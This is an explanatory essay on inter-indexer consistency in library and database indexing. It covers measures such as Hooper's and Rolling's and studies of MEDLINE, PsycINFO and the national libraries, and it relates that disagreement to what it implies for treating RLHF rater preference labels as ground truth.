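# What disagreement among professional indexers implies for ground truth in human feedback labels

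## What do indexers and raters do, and what is ground truth?

Subject indexers describe what a document is about in a few standard terms, so that people who search a library catalogue or a database can find it. Most indexers are trained, and they usually take their terms from a controlled vocabulary, a fixed list of permitted subject terms that often comes with rules for their use. Developers of AI chatbots ask people, here called raters, to compare answers from a language model and record which is better, and they use the records to train the model. In both kinds of work, two people often judge the same item differently. Researchers have measured this disagreement among indexers since the 1950s, and their findings may bear on how far a rater's choice can serve as the correct answer in training an AI system.

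In a hypothetical case, an aid agency publishes a forty-page report on a project that taught village families to grow vegetables behind their houses, because too many of the children were underweight. One indexer assigns the terms *domestic gardens*, *vegetables*, *child nutrition* and *villages*. A colleague with the same training and vocabulary assigns *domestic gardens*, *food security*, *nutrition education* and *development projects*. Of the seven terms they used, only *domestic gardens* appears in both lists. Neither indexer made a mistake, since the report covers all seven topics.

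Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her father has just learnt he has type 2 diabetes, and asks what he should eat. Two raters carefully read two possible answers. The first is a page long and covers food groups, portion sizes and how each affects blood sugar. The second opens with a kind sentence and then proposes three changes to make this week. One rater prefers the long answer because it contains more correct information, while the other prefers the short one because a worried daughter could act on it tonight.

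### How an indexer arrives at a term

The usual account of the indexer's work comes from *Documentation — Methods for examining documents, determining their subjects, and selecting indexing terms* (ISO 5963, 1985), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO withdrew the standard in December 2025, but its division of the work into three stages is still convenient. The indexer determines the document's subject, chooses which aspects of that subject to represent, and translates those aspects into the controlled vocabulary, though in practice the stages overlap.

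To determine a document's subject, the indexer first reads it, though seldom in full. ISO accepted that a complete reading is often impracticable and directed indexers to the title, the abstract, the list of contents, the introduction, the openings of chapters and paragraphs, the conclusion, the tables and their captions, and any words in unusual type. It advised against working from the title alone. The indexer then goes through a checklist. Does the document deal with an action, and with something acted upon? Who or what performs the action, by what means, and where? Does the author take a viewpoint from outside the field, as in a sociological study of religion? For the garden report, this checklist produces many concepts: households, vegetables, underweight children, a training course, a region, an agency and its money.

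An indexer doesn't have to turn every topic in a document into a term. The choice depends on the purpose of the index, and so do two properties that ISO singled out, exhaustivity and specificity. Exhaustivity is how many of a document's topics the indexer is expected to cover, and specificity is how narrow the terms are expected to be. ISO opposed any arbitrary cap on the number of terms, and it allowed a broader term where an author mentions an idea only in passing. This guidance leaves plenty of room for judgment. If one chapter of the garden report describes cooking lessons for mothers, the indexer has to decide whether one chapter is enough to justify the term *nutrition education*, and rereading it won't settle the question.

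Two indexers can agree entirely on what a report is about and still write down different terms when they translate its subject into a controlled vocabulary. A thesaurus, the most common kind of controlled vocabulary, can help prevent such differences by linking synonyms to a single preferred term, so an indexer who thinks of "kitchen gardens" and one who thinks of "home gardens" may both choose *domestic gardens*. ISO told indexers to use the most specific term available, but sometimes no term fits. Then, depending on the system, the indexer either adds a new term immediately or uses a broader one for now and proposes the new one for later.

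ISO's ideal was that a document should be given the same terms, at the same level of exhaustivity, whoever indexed it, though ISO conceded that agencies could not always achieve this. The ideal fits a document-centred view of indexing, in which a document already has a subject and a competent, impartial indexer will find it.

A rival view, request-oriented indexing, starts from the person who will search. *A framework for evaluating automatic indexing or classification* (Golub, Soergel and colleagues, 2016) describes how the indexer first understands the document and then anticipates the topics and uses for which it would be relevant. In 1985 the information scientist Dagobert Soergel put the indexer's question as "under which descriptors should this entity be found?" (quoted in *Request oriented approaches to knowledge organization (KO)*), where a descriptor is a preferred term in a thesaurus.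 The answer depends on who is looking. Nutritionists would want the garden report under *child nutrition*, but officials who plan aid budgets might never search for that term and would want the report under *development projects*.

On this view, two indexes can differ without either being wrong. Hjørland, in *Request oriented indexing*, gives the example of a feminist studies database, which may index a document differently from a historical library. He prefers to call the approach policy-based, because the collection's purpose guides the indexer, whether or not anybody has studied its users. But people who index in advance have to guess what users will ask, and Fidel (1994), in *User‐centered indexing*, points out that they find it very hard to tailor their terms to requests.

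The two views are closer in daily work than in theory. Fidel held that most indexing follows both, and the 1985 standard is a fair example. Golub and colleagues class its definition of indexing as document-oriented, which the three stages certainly are. But ISO also told indexers to consider the questions users may put to the system, to choose the concepts a given community of users would find most appropriate, and to have direct contact with those users if they could. That advice is hard to reconcile with the hope that every indexer will produce the same terms. Uniformity is a reasonable goal within one agency that has one public and one set of rules. But if agencies that serve different people produce identical terms, one of them might be serving its public badly.

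### From a rater's choice to a trained model

Raters work at the start of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe the three stages of RLHF, then criticise the assumptions developers make in them.

A language model produces two answers to the same question, a rater marks the better one, and the developer stores the choice as a preference label. (Some developers have raters score a single answer instead.) The developer then uses these labels to train a reward model, a separate model that takes in a question and an answer and outputs a score. Training adjusts the reward model until the answers that raters preferred tend to score higher. Finally, the developer trains the language model itself. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. No rater needs to see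 these answers. A limited set of human choices therefore influences how the model answers questions the raters never saw, so a flaw in the labels can affect many more answers than the raters judged.

Ghafouri and colleagues find that the procedure assumes that each rater has a preference between the answers, that the task captures that preference, and that pooling raters' choices recovers the true signal where they disagree. They accept that disagreement is mostly random error, and that pooling works, when raters share an understanding of what they are judging, hold stable views, and use an interface that does not distort those views. Many comparisons between a clearly good and a clearly bad answer probably meet these conditions, but the comparison of the diabetes answers does not. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to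 another and actionable to a third. When raters interpret the word differently, a developer who pools their choices is averaging judgments of different qualities.

Human preference labels are no longer the only source of reward. In mathematics and programming, software can often check whether an answer is right, and then the reward needs no rater; Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers verifier-based objectives as well as rewards from preferences. For other tasks, a developer may have a second language model compare answers, or may write grading criteria for people or models to apply. The mix differs between developers, and outsiders seldom learn the proportions. Still, Ghafouri and colleagues (2026) call RLHF the dominant paradigm for aligning language models with human values, and the substitutes also rely on human judgment, because someone has to write the criteria and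 decide whether the AI judge's verdicts are good. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore extend their argument to constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against written principles, and to the evaluation of finished models. No program can check which of the two diabetes answers is better, and an AI judge told only to prefer the more helpful one faces the same choice as the raters did.

### What counts as the correct label

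Ground truth is the label that developers treat as correct when they train or test a model. The term is common in remote sensing, where a surveyor can visit a field to check whether a patch on an aerial photograph is wheat. An answer key, or gold standard, is a stored set of these labels that a developer uses to score the output of a person or a system. Some tasks allow a similar direct check, such as running a program to see whether it crashes. But when the label is the subject of a report, or the better of two pieces of advice, a developer can check it only by asking more people.

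Automation does not remove this problem. The US National Library of Medicine now uses an algorithm to assign subject headings in MEDLINE, its database of medical articles. In *Algorithmic indexing in MEDLINE frequently overlooks important concepts*, Amar-Zifkin, Ekmekjian and colleagues (2025) took a sample of MEDLINE records from February and March 2023 and counted those whose headings represented the publication's main concepts. They first had to decide what the main concepts were, so their check on the algorithm depended on the kind of judgment about which indexers disagree.

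Whether a label is correct also depends on the indexing policy. Golub and colleagues, citing Soergel, note that a subject that is right in a system of high exhaustivity may be an error in a system of low exhaustivity. *Nutrition education* is a good term for the garden report if the agency wants every chapter covered, but a mistake if it wants only the main theme. An answer key that omits the policy is therefore missing part of what makes its answers correct.

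Two people may label the same item differently for at least three reasons. The first is **label noise**, which is variation from slips, inattention or misreading that the person would correct on reflection, as when an indexer skips the chapter on cooking lessons or a rater clicks on the wrong answer. The second is **legitimate plurality**, the variation that remains among careful, informed people because more than one answer is defensible. The third is **underspecification**, where the instructions leave the task open and people fill the gap in their own ways. For example, nobody told the indexers whether the collection was for nutritionists or for planners, and nobody told the raters whether "better" meant better informed or easier to act on.

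The remedy depends on which of these causes the disagreement. More labels per item will help with noise, since slips in different directions tend to cancel, but not with underspecification, which requires a clearer instruction. Ghafouri and colleagues make a similar distinction for raters. If disagreement comes from real differences in values, a developer might reasonably fit the model to different users, but if raters have read the criterion differently, the questionnaire needs to be fixed.

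The label looks the same in every case. Giving the same person the same item some weeks later measures self-consistency, the degree to which the person gives the same answer again. This catches a good deal of noise but, as Ghafouri and colleagues note, misses a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", because that rater gives the same answer every time. To detect this, researchers have to ask raters how they understood the question, or spell out the instruction and see whether the disagreement goes away.

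Even that test can be inconclusive. Suppose the developer adds a rule that the shorter answer wins whenever both are accurate. The raters of the diabetes answers will now agree, but we can't tell from their agreement alone whether the rule filled a gap the developer had overlooked or suppressed a difference of opinion worth knowing about. Some raters also have no view and answer only because the task requires it. Their labels don't fit any of the three headings well. They are closest to noise in their effect, since they carry no information about what anyone values, but reflection wouldn't correct them because these raters have no underlying view to discover.

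Professional indexers have long disagreed with one another. Golub and colleagues cite a 1984 review of 57 studies, of which only 18 found consistency above 50%. If trained people with a written vocabulary and a manual disagree this often, it would be surprising if raters with a one-line instruction did not. Developers who train on raters' choices as ground truth may therefore be treating some answers as errors when the question was badly posed or has more than one reasonable answer.

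The analogy between indexers and raters has to be tested, because their tasks differ. An indexer picks several terms out of thousands, while a rater usually picks one of two answers. Raters choosing at random would agree half the time and indexers choosing at random would almost never match, so the two groups' agreement percentages cannot be compared directly. The consequences also differ, because a searcher who finds nothing under *child nutrition* can try *food security*, but a chatbot user cannot look up the answer that the reward model scored lower. Evidence about indexers can suggest what to look for in preference labels, but studies of raters are needed to show whether it is there.

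## How often do professional indexers agree?

The two indexers of the garden report chose four terms each and had only *domestic gardens* in common. Their agreement is 14% by one standard measure and 25% by another. A published figure therefore means little until the reader knows which measure the researchers used and what they counted as a match.

### Scoring the overlap between two lists

Many researchers use a measure that Robert Hooper proposed in 1965. Iivonen (1993), in *Johdonmukaisuuden laskeminen tiedon tallennuksen ja haun tutkimuksessa*, a Finnish study of how to calculate consistency, traces it to a method that Dorothy Rodgers had described in 1961. Let A be the number of terms that both indexers used, M the number that only one of them used, and N the number that only the other used. Hooper divided the shared terms by all the different terms in the two lists:

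Hooper's measure = A / (A + M + N)

In 1981 Rolling proposed counting the shared terms twice, once for each list in which they appear:

Rolling's measure = 2A / (2A + M + N)

Suppose one indexer assigns 8 terms, a colleague assigns 10, and 6 of the terms are the same. Then A is 6, M is 2 and N is 4. Hooper's measure gives 6/12, or 50%, and Rolling's gives 12/18, or 67%. Rolling's figure is always higher unless the lists are identical or share no terms. The gap is widest, at about 17 percentage points, when Hooper's figure is near 41%, and many results for indexers are close to that.

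Both measures fall when one list is longer than the other, even if neither indexer made a mistake. Suppose one indexer assigns 5 terms, and a colleague assigns the same 5 plus 5 more that also fit the document. Hooper's measure gives 5/10, or 50%, the maximum for lists of these lengths. (Rolling's maximum is 67%.) The indexers may have disagreed only about how many topics deserve a term, yet Hooper's measure gives them the same 50% as the pair with 8 and 10 terms, in which each indexer chose terms the other did not.

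A researcher can tell such cases apart by dividing the number of shared terms by the length of each indexer's list, as Iivonen also describes. All of the shorter list then matches, but only half of the longer one. The distinction matters when a developer uses one person's list as an answer key. If the key is the 10-term list, a program that produces the 5-term list makes no errors but misses half the subjects. If the key is the 5-term list, a program that produces the 10-term list misses nothing, but half its terms count as wrong.

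With more than two indexers, the usual method is to score every pair and average the scores, so one unusual indexer can lower the result a lot. Iivonen gives an example with four lists of terms for a Finnish book on industrial disputes at a group of paper mills. Three of the indexers average 31% on Hooper's measure. The fourth shares no terms with the others, and including that list lowers the average to 16%. Rolling's simplest formula for a group gives even lower scores because it counts only the terms that every indexer used, which are usually few. In an earlier Finnish test, ten indexers used 167 different terms for ten works, and only three of those terms were used by all ten indexers.

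The fourth indexer of the paper-mill book wrote *labour disputes* where the others wrote *strikes* or *industrial action*, which was a difference in wording, not a misreading. Iivonen then scored the same lists by concept instead of by exact term, treating those three terms as one concept and merging the paper industry with the wood-processing industry. Average agreement rose from 16% to 45%.

Counting only exact matches makes sense because many search systems do the same, so a search for *strikes* may not find a book indexed under *labour disputes*. But a researcher who wants to know whether indexers saw the same subjects in a book should count matching concepts, and it is hard to decide which terms belong to one concept. Iivonen cites two researchers who merged *medical education* with *medical services* because the terms probably meant the same thing in the journals they were studying,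 though merging them would be a mistake in most other collections.

Medelyan and Witten (2006), in *Measuring inter-indexer consistency using a thesaurus*, proposed a measure that can give partial credit for related terms. They represent an indexer's choices as a vector, a row of numbers with one place for every term in the vocabulary. In the simplest form, each number is 1 if the indexer chose the term and 0 if not. The consistency score is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which in this form equals the number of shared terms divided by the square root of the product of the two list lengths. Lists of 8 and 10 terms that share 6 score 6/√80, or 67%, and a 5-term list contained in a 10-term list scores 71%.

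The researcher can then use the thesaurus to find related terms. The two lists for the garden report have a plain cosine of 25%. If the thesaurus links *child nutrition* to *nutrition education*, and the researcher enters 0.5 for a term that the indexer did not choose but that is linked to one the indexer did, the cosine rises to 47%. With 0.2, it is 35%. Medelyan and Witten believe that their measure is more accurate and realistic than counting exact matches. It does count near misses, but someone has to decide how much weight to give them, and that decision can change the result by more than the choice between Hooper's and Rolling's measures.

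None of these measures subtracts the matches that would occur by chance, though such matches are rare in a large vocabulary.

### What the reviews found

Markey's 1984 review covered 57 studies, according to Golub and colleagues, and agreement between indexers ranged from 4% to 84%. Iivonen describes the same review as covering 25 studies with a top figure of 82%, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain, but the range is very wide. Leonard's 1977 review covered 34 studies, in which agreement ranged from 12.6% to 65%. According to Iivonen, the average in most studies was about 30% to 40%.

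Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva (2011), in *Evaluation of controlled vocabularies by inter-indexer consistency*, reported that consistency in studies since the 1960s ranged from roughly 10% to 60%, and concluded that inconsistency is an inherent feature of indexing. That conclusion is hard to avoid, since even the higher figures leave plenty of disagreement. But the range is too wide to predict how consistent a particular group of indexers will be, and for that the design of each study matters more than the number of studies.

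### Documents that were indexed twice by accident

The staff of a large database sometimes index the same document twice by mistake. These duplicates are better evidence of agreement than most experiments because both indexers were doing their normal job, with a vocabulary they used every day, and neither knew that anyone would compare the results. Indexers in an experiment know that a researcher is watching, so they may take more care than usual. They may also take less, because nobody will ever search for the documents using their terms. Duplicates also show the inconsistencies that searchers actually faced, after any checking the organisation normally did.

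Accidental duplicates also have drawbacks as evidence. They aren't a random sample, and a researcher who finds them years later can seldom ask the indexers what they were thinking. Iivonen reports that indexers agree with themselves clearly more often than with one another, so a duplicate will inflate the measured agreement between people if the same person indexed the document both times.

The largest study of this kind, Funk and Reid's *Indexing consistency in MEDLINE* (1983), compared the two sets of index terms given to each of 760 twice-indexed articles from 42 journal issues. Funk and Reid thought MEDLINE probably represented the state of the art in manual indexing, with highly trained indexers, an excellent vocabulary and exemplary quality control. Their results therefore show roughly what a well-run system could achieve at the time.

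Agreement varied with the type of term. *12 years on* (Mork, Aronson and Demner-Fushman, 2017) reports 55.4% agreement across all headings on Hooper's measure. Agreement was 74.7% for check tags, a short set of headings that indexers must consider for every article and that cover such things as species, sex and age group. It was 56.6% for geographic terms and 48.2% for the remaining main headings, such as *Lung*.

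Assigning check tags is the part of this work most like answering fixed questions, such as whether a study was about humans and whether they were male or female. Agreement is higher on these tags, as one would expect, though some of it must be chance because there are so few possible answers. The 48.2% for main headings better shows how much indexers agree when they decide for themselves which subjects to record. Funk and Reid also found more agreement on an article's central concepts than on its peripheral points, and less when indexers added a subheading to narrow a main heading. The article's length and language made no difference.

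Smaller studies of the same system produced similar results. Mork and colleagues report 46.1% agreement for a 1968 study by Lancaster and 48.2% for a 1975 study by Leonard, both across all headings. Lancaster's study had only 16 articles, so its result may be close to the others partly by chance.

Leininger (2000), in *Interindexer consistency in PsychINFO*, examined 60 records from PsycINFO, a psychology database, that staff had accidentally processed twice between 1996 and 1998. Overall agreement was 49.0% on Hooper's measure and 63.3% on Rolling's, so agreement on the same records could be reported as less than half or nearly two thirds, depending on the measure.

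PsycINFO indexers mark some of their terms as major. When Leininger compared only the major terms in the two indexers' lists, agreement fell to 43.2% on Hooper's measure. When one indexer's major terms could match any term in the other's list, agreement was 49.3%. The first comparison is stricter because both indexers have to choose the term and mark it as major, so the 43.2% figure does not necessarily contradict the MEDLINE finding that indexers agree more about central concepts.

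Agreement on the classification codes, which place a record in a broad subject area, was 44.2% on Hooper's measure and 45.0% on Rolling's. The two figures are probably close because most records carried a single code, and a pair of single codes scores either 0 or 100% on both measures. One pattern that fits both figures exactly is 25 records with identical codes, 3 where one indexer added a second code, and 32 with no code in common. If that is right, the indexers put more than half of these records in different subject areas, which shows that people can disagree often even when they have few labels to assign.

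### Staged tests

Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva asked nine professionals from documentation centres to index three abstracts of information science articles. They split the professionals into groups of three and gave each group a different vocabulary. Agreement was 55.7% in the group with a plain list of terms, 31.3% in the group with a standard thesaurus, and 23.7% in the group whose thesaurus also defined every term. The figures use Hooper's measure, with half credit for near matches such as *librarians* and *reference librarians*.

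This is thin evidence that the choice of vocabulary affects agreement. Each figure is an average of nine comparisons, from three pairs of people and three abstracts. Each group had different members, so one unusual indexer could account for much of the difference. The professionals had also never used these vocabularies before, whereas people who index for a living usually know the vocabulary they work with. Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva call for more research and say they can't tell how much of the inconsistency arose when people read the abstracts and how much when they picked terms from the vocabulary.

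Pictures may be even harder to index consistently, because the indexer often has little text to work from. Vaughan Hughes and Rafferty (2011), in *Inter‐indexer consistency in graphic materials indexing at the National Library of Wales*, had different indexers at the library assign subject terms to the same images. Consistency ranged from 10.8% to 48.0%. The indexers assigned an average of 3.8 terms to each image, but one averaged 2.5 and another 4.7, which would have limited their agreement even if they had seen the same things in every picture. Consistency was about the same for photographs as for other kinds of image. It tended to rise with the number of terms, the reverse of what researchers usually find for text. This was a small study in one institution, so the trend may not hold elsewhere.

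### Two organisations with one vocabulary

The duplicates in MEDLINE and PsycINFO came from people who worked for the same organisation under the same policy. Agreement is much lower when the two lists come from different organisations, even if both use the same vocabulary.

The clearest example is from agriculture. In 1985 the US National Agricultural Library adopted, with some changes, a thesaurus that the Commonwealth Agricultural Bureaux in Britain had published the year before. In *Indexing Consistency* (1991), Reich and Biever compared the terms both organisations had given to the same articles from 1986, 185 from an agronomy journal and 51 from an animal nutrition journal. They converted British spellings to American and removed place names from the British lists, because the American library recorded places elsewhere. Agreement was 24% for the agronomy articles and 45% for the animal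 nutrition articles.

These figures use Rolling's formula, so they are higher than they would be on Hooper's measure. The two lists for the agronomy articles averaged 8.8 and 9.8 terms, with 2.2 in common. That is about 13% on Hooper's measure, compared with about 29% for animal nutrition. The number of shared terms was almost the same for both journals, 2.2 and 2.6, so the percentages differ mainly because the agronomy lists were longer.

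Some of the mismatches are trivial. One organisation used *planting date* where the other used *sowing date*, and *crop density* where the other used *plant density*. In other cases the indexers worked at different levels of detail. For one article, the British list had *rumen gases*, while the American list had three separate gases. Reich and Biever concluded that searchers would often have to enter every plausible term for an idea, and so lose the precision that a detailed vocabulary is supposed to give them.

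Tonta's *A Study of Indexing Consistency Between Library of Congress and British Library* (1991) found similar disagreement between professional cataloguers at the two national libraries. Both libraries had assigned Library of Congress subject headings to the same 82 titles, published in 1987, on library and information science, the cataloguers' own field. Average agreement on Hooper's measure was 16% for exact matches and 36% with partial matches included.

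If the raters who label data for AI developers are like indexers in this respect, high agreement among raters at one contractor would not show that raters at another contractor, with different instructions, would give the same labels. Only studies of raters can establish whether they resemble indexers in this way.

### Why the figures can't simply be averaged

The results for text are easier to compare on one measure, so the figures for Reich and Biever below are converted from their average list lengths.

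| Who indexed the documents | Documents | Agreement on Hooper's measure |
|---|---|---|
| MEDLINE indexers (Funk and Reid) | 760 articles | 55% |
| PsycINFO indexers (Leininger) | 60 records | 49% |
| Two agricultural organisations, animal nutrition (Reich and Biever) | 51 articles | about 29% |
| Library of Congress and British Library (Tonta) | 82 titles | 16% (exact matches) |
| Two agricultural organisations, agronomy (Reich and Biever) | 185 articles | about 13% |

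The unweighted average of the five rows is about a third. Weighting each row by its number of documents raises the average to 44%, because two thirds of the documents come from MEDLINE. Neither average describes a real group of indexers or would help predict how well the next pair will agree.

Even on a single measure, the rows count different things. The MEDLINE figure includes the check tags, and without them and the geographic terms it would be 48%. Reich and Biever left out place names. A Library of Congress heading can combine several ideas in one string, so two cataloguers who agree on the main idea but qualify it differently don't have an exact match. The rows also differ in the size of the vocabulary, the number of terms per document and the rules for choosing terms. Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva suggest a meta-analysis, which could try to adjust for these differences, but it would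 need the original lists of terms and not just the percentages.

In the table, pairs of indexers from the same organisation agreed on about half their terms, far more than pairs from different organisations did. The subjects and vocabularies also varied, so the table can't show that the difference in organisation caused the lower agreement.

More recent figures from MEDLINE cover far more articles but are harder to interpret, because they compare people with a program. Mork and colleagues report how often the National Library of Medicine's indexing software matched its human indexers in the year to November 2014. Agreement across all headings was 41% for 673,125 articles. It was 54% for a subset of 27,068 articles from journals where the software performed especially well, almost the same as the 55% between two people in 1983. But in those journals the human indexer started from the software's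 list, then added missing headings and deleted wrong ones. The two lists were not independent, and some of the agreement may only mean that the indexer left a suggestion alone. Agreement between raters and an AI judge would have the same weakness if the raters saw the judge's verdict first.

MEDLINE is unlikely to produce another set of duplicates like the one from 1983, because an algorithm now assigns the headings. Giustini, Amar-Zifkin and colleagues (2026), in *Automated indexing in MEDLINE and the Medical Text Indexer (MTI), 2000–2025*, report that the current algorithm is a neural network introduced in 2024. People still need to correct about a third of the records, but they now start from the software's terms.

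## Why do trained indexers disagree?

A consistency score measures how far two lists of terms differ, but not why. Iivonen notes that finding the causes also requires other evidence, such as the indexers' own explanations. The mismatched terms offer clues too, and can be sorted by what would remove each mismatch. A second reading corrects a slip, a shared rule removes a difference in policy, and a vocabulary with one permitted term per concept removes a difference in wording. None of these will help if two indexers disagree about what the document is useful for.

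### Slips and omissions

Some index terms are plainly wrong. *Goals and strategies for the indexing of publication types and study designs* (2026) collects error rates for headings in MEDLINE. Of the articles under *Malus*, the apple tree genus, 8% were about another kind of apple, such as a brand name. Anyone who reread those articles would delete the heading. In a set of case reports under *Papilledema*, swelling of the optic nerve, the heading was wrong for 41%. By contrast, human indexers missed only about 3% of randomised controlled trials, a common and important type of article.

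These figures don't give a general rate of slips, because the high ones come from very specific headings and the research covers automated as well as human indexing. Some of the errors come from confusing related ideas rather than from slips. About 27% of the articles under *Overdiagnosis* were about related ideas, such as misdiagnosis or overtreatment. An indexer who confuses these ideas will repeat the mistake on a second reading, so a clear definition would help more than a reminder to take care.

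Golub and colleagues repeat a list of indexing errors compiled by the information scientist F. W. Lancaster. Indexers may omit an important subject or assign an obviously incorrect one, but they may also assign more subjects or use broader terms than the indexing policy allows. Nobody can identify violations of the policy from the document alone. The National Library of Medicine has never published its guidelines for MEDLINE indexers, so an outsider who finds a heading missing may not know whether the indexer overlooked the subject or followed a rule.

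### Different policies

The American library in Reich and Biever's comparison told its indexers to use a crop's scientific name before harvest and its common name afterwards, which contradicted the instructions in the thesaurus. An article about unharvested maize could therefore get *Zea mays* from one organisation and *maize* from the other, though both indexers had followed their rules.

Policies on exhaustivity have a similar effect. *The wisdom of the cataloguers* (Steele, 2011) describes the Library of Congress rule that a topic merits a heading if it takes up at least 20% of the work. Under that rule, the cooking lessons in the garden report would need to take up at least eight of its forty pages to merit a heading.

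In *The subject cataloging of monographs with the use of keywords*, Shoham and Kedar (2001) had 16 library science students index 50 non-fiction books, then compared the 800 records with an answer key by three experienced indexers. The students' most frequent mistake was to assign a term to a subject that took up less than 20% of the book. In a library that wanted every chapter covered, many of those terms would have been correct.

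A program can break a policy in the same way. *DNB-AI-Project at SemEval-2025 Task 5* (2025) describes an indexing system that combined several language models. Its developers tested it against terms from subject specialists at TIB, the German national library of science and technology. They observed that a term could break the specialists' formal rules even when it was specific and helpful. They also suspected that many of the specialists' terms for articles were hard to infer from the title and abstract, the only text the system had. People who read different parts of a document may disagree for the same reason.

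Rules on specificity are harder to apply than a 20% threshold. Reich and Biever found that, for one article, the British organisation listed five species of grass while the American library gave only the botanical family, which also includes grasses not covered in the article. A rule to use the most specific term would favour the five species. But Steele explains that in the Library of Congress manual, specificity is a relation between a heading and a particular work, so a broad heading like *Sociology* is specific enough for an introductory sociology textbook. Cataloguers must judge a book's scope before applying the rule, and they may judge it differently.

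### Different words for the same concept

For another article in Reich and Biever's study, the American indexer chose *cold injury*, *survival* and *winter hardiness*, and the British indexer chose *winter survival* and *cold resistance*. None of the terms matched, although both indexers were describing how plants cope with low temperatures. The thesaurus allowed all five terms, so it couldn't prevent the mismatch.

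Iivonen proposed separating differences in wording from differences in substance by relaxing the definition of a match in three stages. At first, only synonyms and variants such as singular and plural count as the same concept. Next, broader and narrower terms, such as *industrial action* and *strikes*, also count as matches. Finally, terms with a well-known association, such as an activity and the tool it requires, count too. Iivonen calls agreement at this last stage aspect consistency, because two indexers may have noticed the same aspect of a document without naming the same concept.

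Indexers agree considerably more about which concepts to record than about how to express them. *Interindexer consistency and the indexing environment* (Iivonen, 1990) compared indexers from several organisations and found low consistency overall, but clear differences depending on whether the comparison used terms, concepts or aspects. The increase in consistency from terms to concepts roughly measures how much disagreement a stricter vocabulary might remove.

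The distinction between differences in wording and differences in policy is rough because the two overlap. Suppose one organisation indexes a document under a grass species and another indexes it under the species' botanical family. A researcher who treats the two terms as one concept will score them as a match, but the organisations may have had different rules about how specific their terms should be.

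### Different views of what a document is for

Michel Foucault's *The Order of Things* is a history of how European scholars organised knowledge. Steele collected the book's subject headings from 36 records at 20 academic libraries in six countries. The heading *Learning and scholarship* appeared 32 times, *Civilization--History* 21 times, *Postmodernism* 12 times and *Knowledge, Theory of* 12 times. One record had *Learning and scholarship--Europe*.

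All five are valid Library of Congress headings, and each would help some readers. A philosophy student might look for the book under the theory of knowledge, and a student of literary criticism under postmodernism. Rereading the book would not show that one of these readers matters more. A library could write a rule that favours one of them, but it would be choosing whom to serve.

Libraries often copy records from one another, so 32 records with the same heading may represent far fewer independent decisions.

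### Why agreement falls after the main topic

According to Golub and colleagues, indexers tend to choose the same first term, for the document's main subject, and to diverge as they add more. This is also why the MEDLINE duplicates showed more agreement on central concepts. Simple arithmetic shows why one would expect this pattern even from careful indexers.

Suppose two indexers work independently, and each has probability *p* of including a given topic. Both include it with probability *p*², and at least one does with probability 2*p* − *p*². When the topic appears in at least one list, the chance that it appears in both is therefore

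*p*² / (2*p* − *p*²) = *p* / (2 − *p*)

The result is 90% for a main topic that 95% of indexers would include, 33% for a topic that half would include, and 11% for one that a fifth would include.

Suppose each document in a large set has one topic of the 95% kind, three of the 50% kind and five of the 20% kind. If the policy limits indexers to the main topic, agreement on Hooper's measure, pooled over all the documents, is about 90%. It drops to 51% if they also consider the three 50% topics, and to 37% if they consider all nine. The indexers are equally careful in each case, but a longer list contains more borderline topics.

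The size of the vocabulary matters because indexers who agree on a topic must still choose a term for it. If the vocabulary offers four equally suitable terms, two indexers who each choose one at random will match a quarter of the time. The agricultural thesaurus had 48,000 terms, many of them near equivalents. A vocabulary that was large only because it covered more fields should cause less disagreement, since someone indexing an article about maize would not need to choose among the names of fish.

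In *Indexing consistency in Information Science Abstracts*, Sievert and Andrews (1991) found that indexers agreed most on terms from a small controlled vocabulary and least on terms they could also take from ordinary language. Agreement also seemed to fall as the number of terms per article rose. There are exceptions, such as the picture indexers at the National Library of Wales, who tended to agree more when they assigned more terms.

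### What a second indexing by the same person can show

In the arithmetic above, a topic could have a 50% probability of being included for two reasons. Half the indexers might always include it while the other half never do, or every indexer might include it on some days and not others. To tell these apart, researchers have to ask the same person to index the same document twice.

*A study of indexer consistency* (Hurwitz, 1969) tested people who indexed books chapter by chapter from a list of subject headings. To measure self-consistency, Hurwitz had indexers re-index selected chapters four to six months after they indexed the whole book. To measure agreement between people, she had a second person with similar subject background and experience re-index chapters. This matching makes training a less likely cause of any difference between the two.

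The long interval between indexings also matters, because people who remember their earlier terms may simply repeat them. Iivonen rules out two indexings on the same day for this reason. In her own test, with a month between indexings, indexers agreed more with themselves than with one another on both terms and concepts. Memory may have raised their agreement with themselves a little even after a month, but the result suggests that much of the disagreement between indexers comes from lasting differences between them rather than day-to-day lapses.

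A lasting difference between indexers may still be an error, such as one indexer always confusing overdiagnosis with misdiagnosis. It may also be a habit from a former employer, or a considered view of what readers need. An indexer could be highly self-consistent in any of these cases, so self-consistency alone doesn't identify the cause.

Low self-consistency is just as ambiguous. Suppose the indexer of the garden report has room for one more term and thinks *food security* and *child nutrition* are equally good. She chooses *food security* in March and *child nutrition* in September. A researcher would record an inconsistency, but she made no mistake either time. An indexer might also change her choice because she has learnt more about the subject or because the agency has changed its rules. Self-consistency can therefore help separate stable differences from unstable ones, but someone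 has to examine the terms to decide which are defensible.

### Are most headings simply right or wrong?

In 1993 Svenonius and McGarry tested the hypothesis that the choice of a Library of Congress subject heading is clearly right or wrong at least 80% of the time. According to Hjørland's *Consistency in Knowledge Organization* (2006), they studied 100 books and found that cataloguers can assign headings objectively. To increase consistency, they recommended better links between headings, more notes on what each heading covers, and better training. These remedies make sense if most disagreement comes from error or unclear rules.

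Thomas Mann, whose 1997 article Steele discusses, similarly argued that the rule of using the most specific heading lets a competent cataloguer find the correct one among several candidates. Steele replies that a researcher who decides which heading is correct must first do the cataloguer's job, so the researcher's decision is another subjective judgment.

This reply has some force in close cases, but some headings are clearly wrong. Nobody would defend *Malus* as a heading for an article about a brand. A cataloguer may also be certain that *Botany* is wrong for Foucault's book and still have several good headings to choose from. Svenonius and McGarry could therefore be correct that most headings are clearly right or wrong, and cataloguers could still produce different lists without error. Their hypothesis also allows for up to a fifth of cases with no clear answer.

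In *Syntagmatic relationships and indexing consistency on a larger scale*, Olson and Wolfram (2008) had 64 library science students each assign up to five terms to the same article. A few terms were popular, while many others were used by only a few students. The terms also fell into groups that tended to appear together in students' lists. Most of the linked pairs were terms that combine to describe a subject, such as *vegetables* and *child nutrition*, rather than terms that could replace each other.

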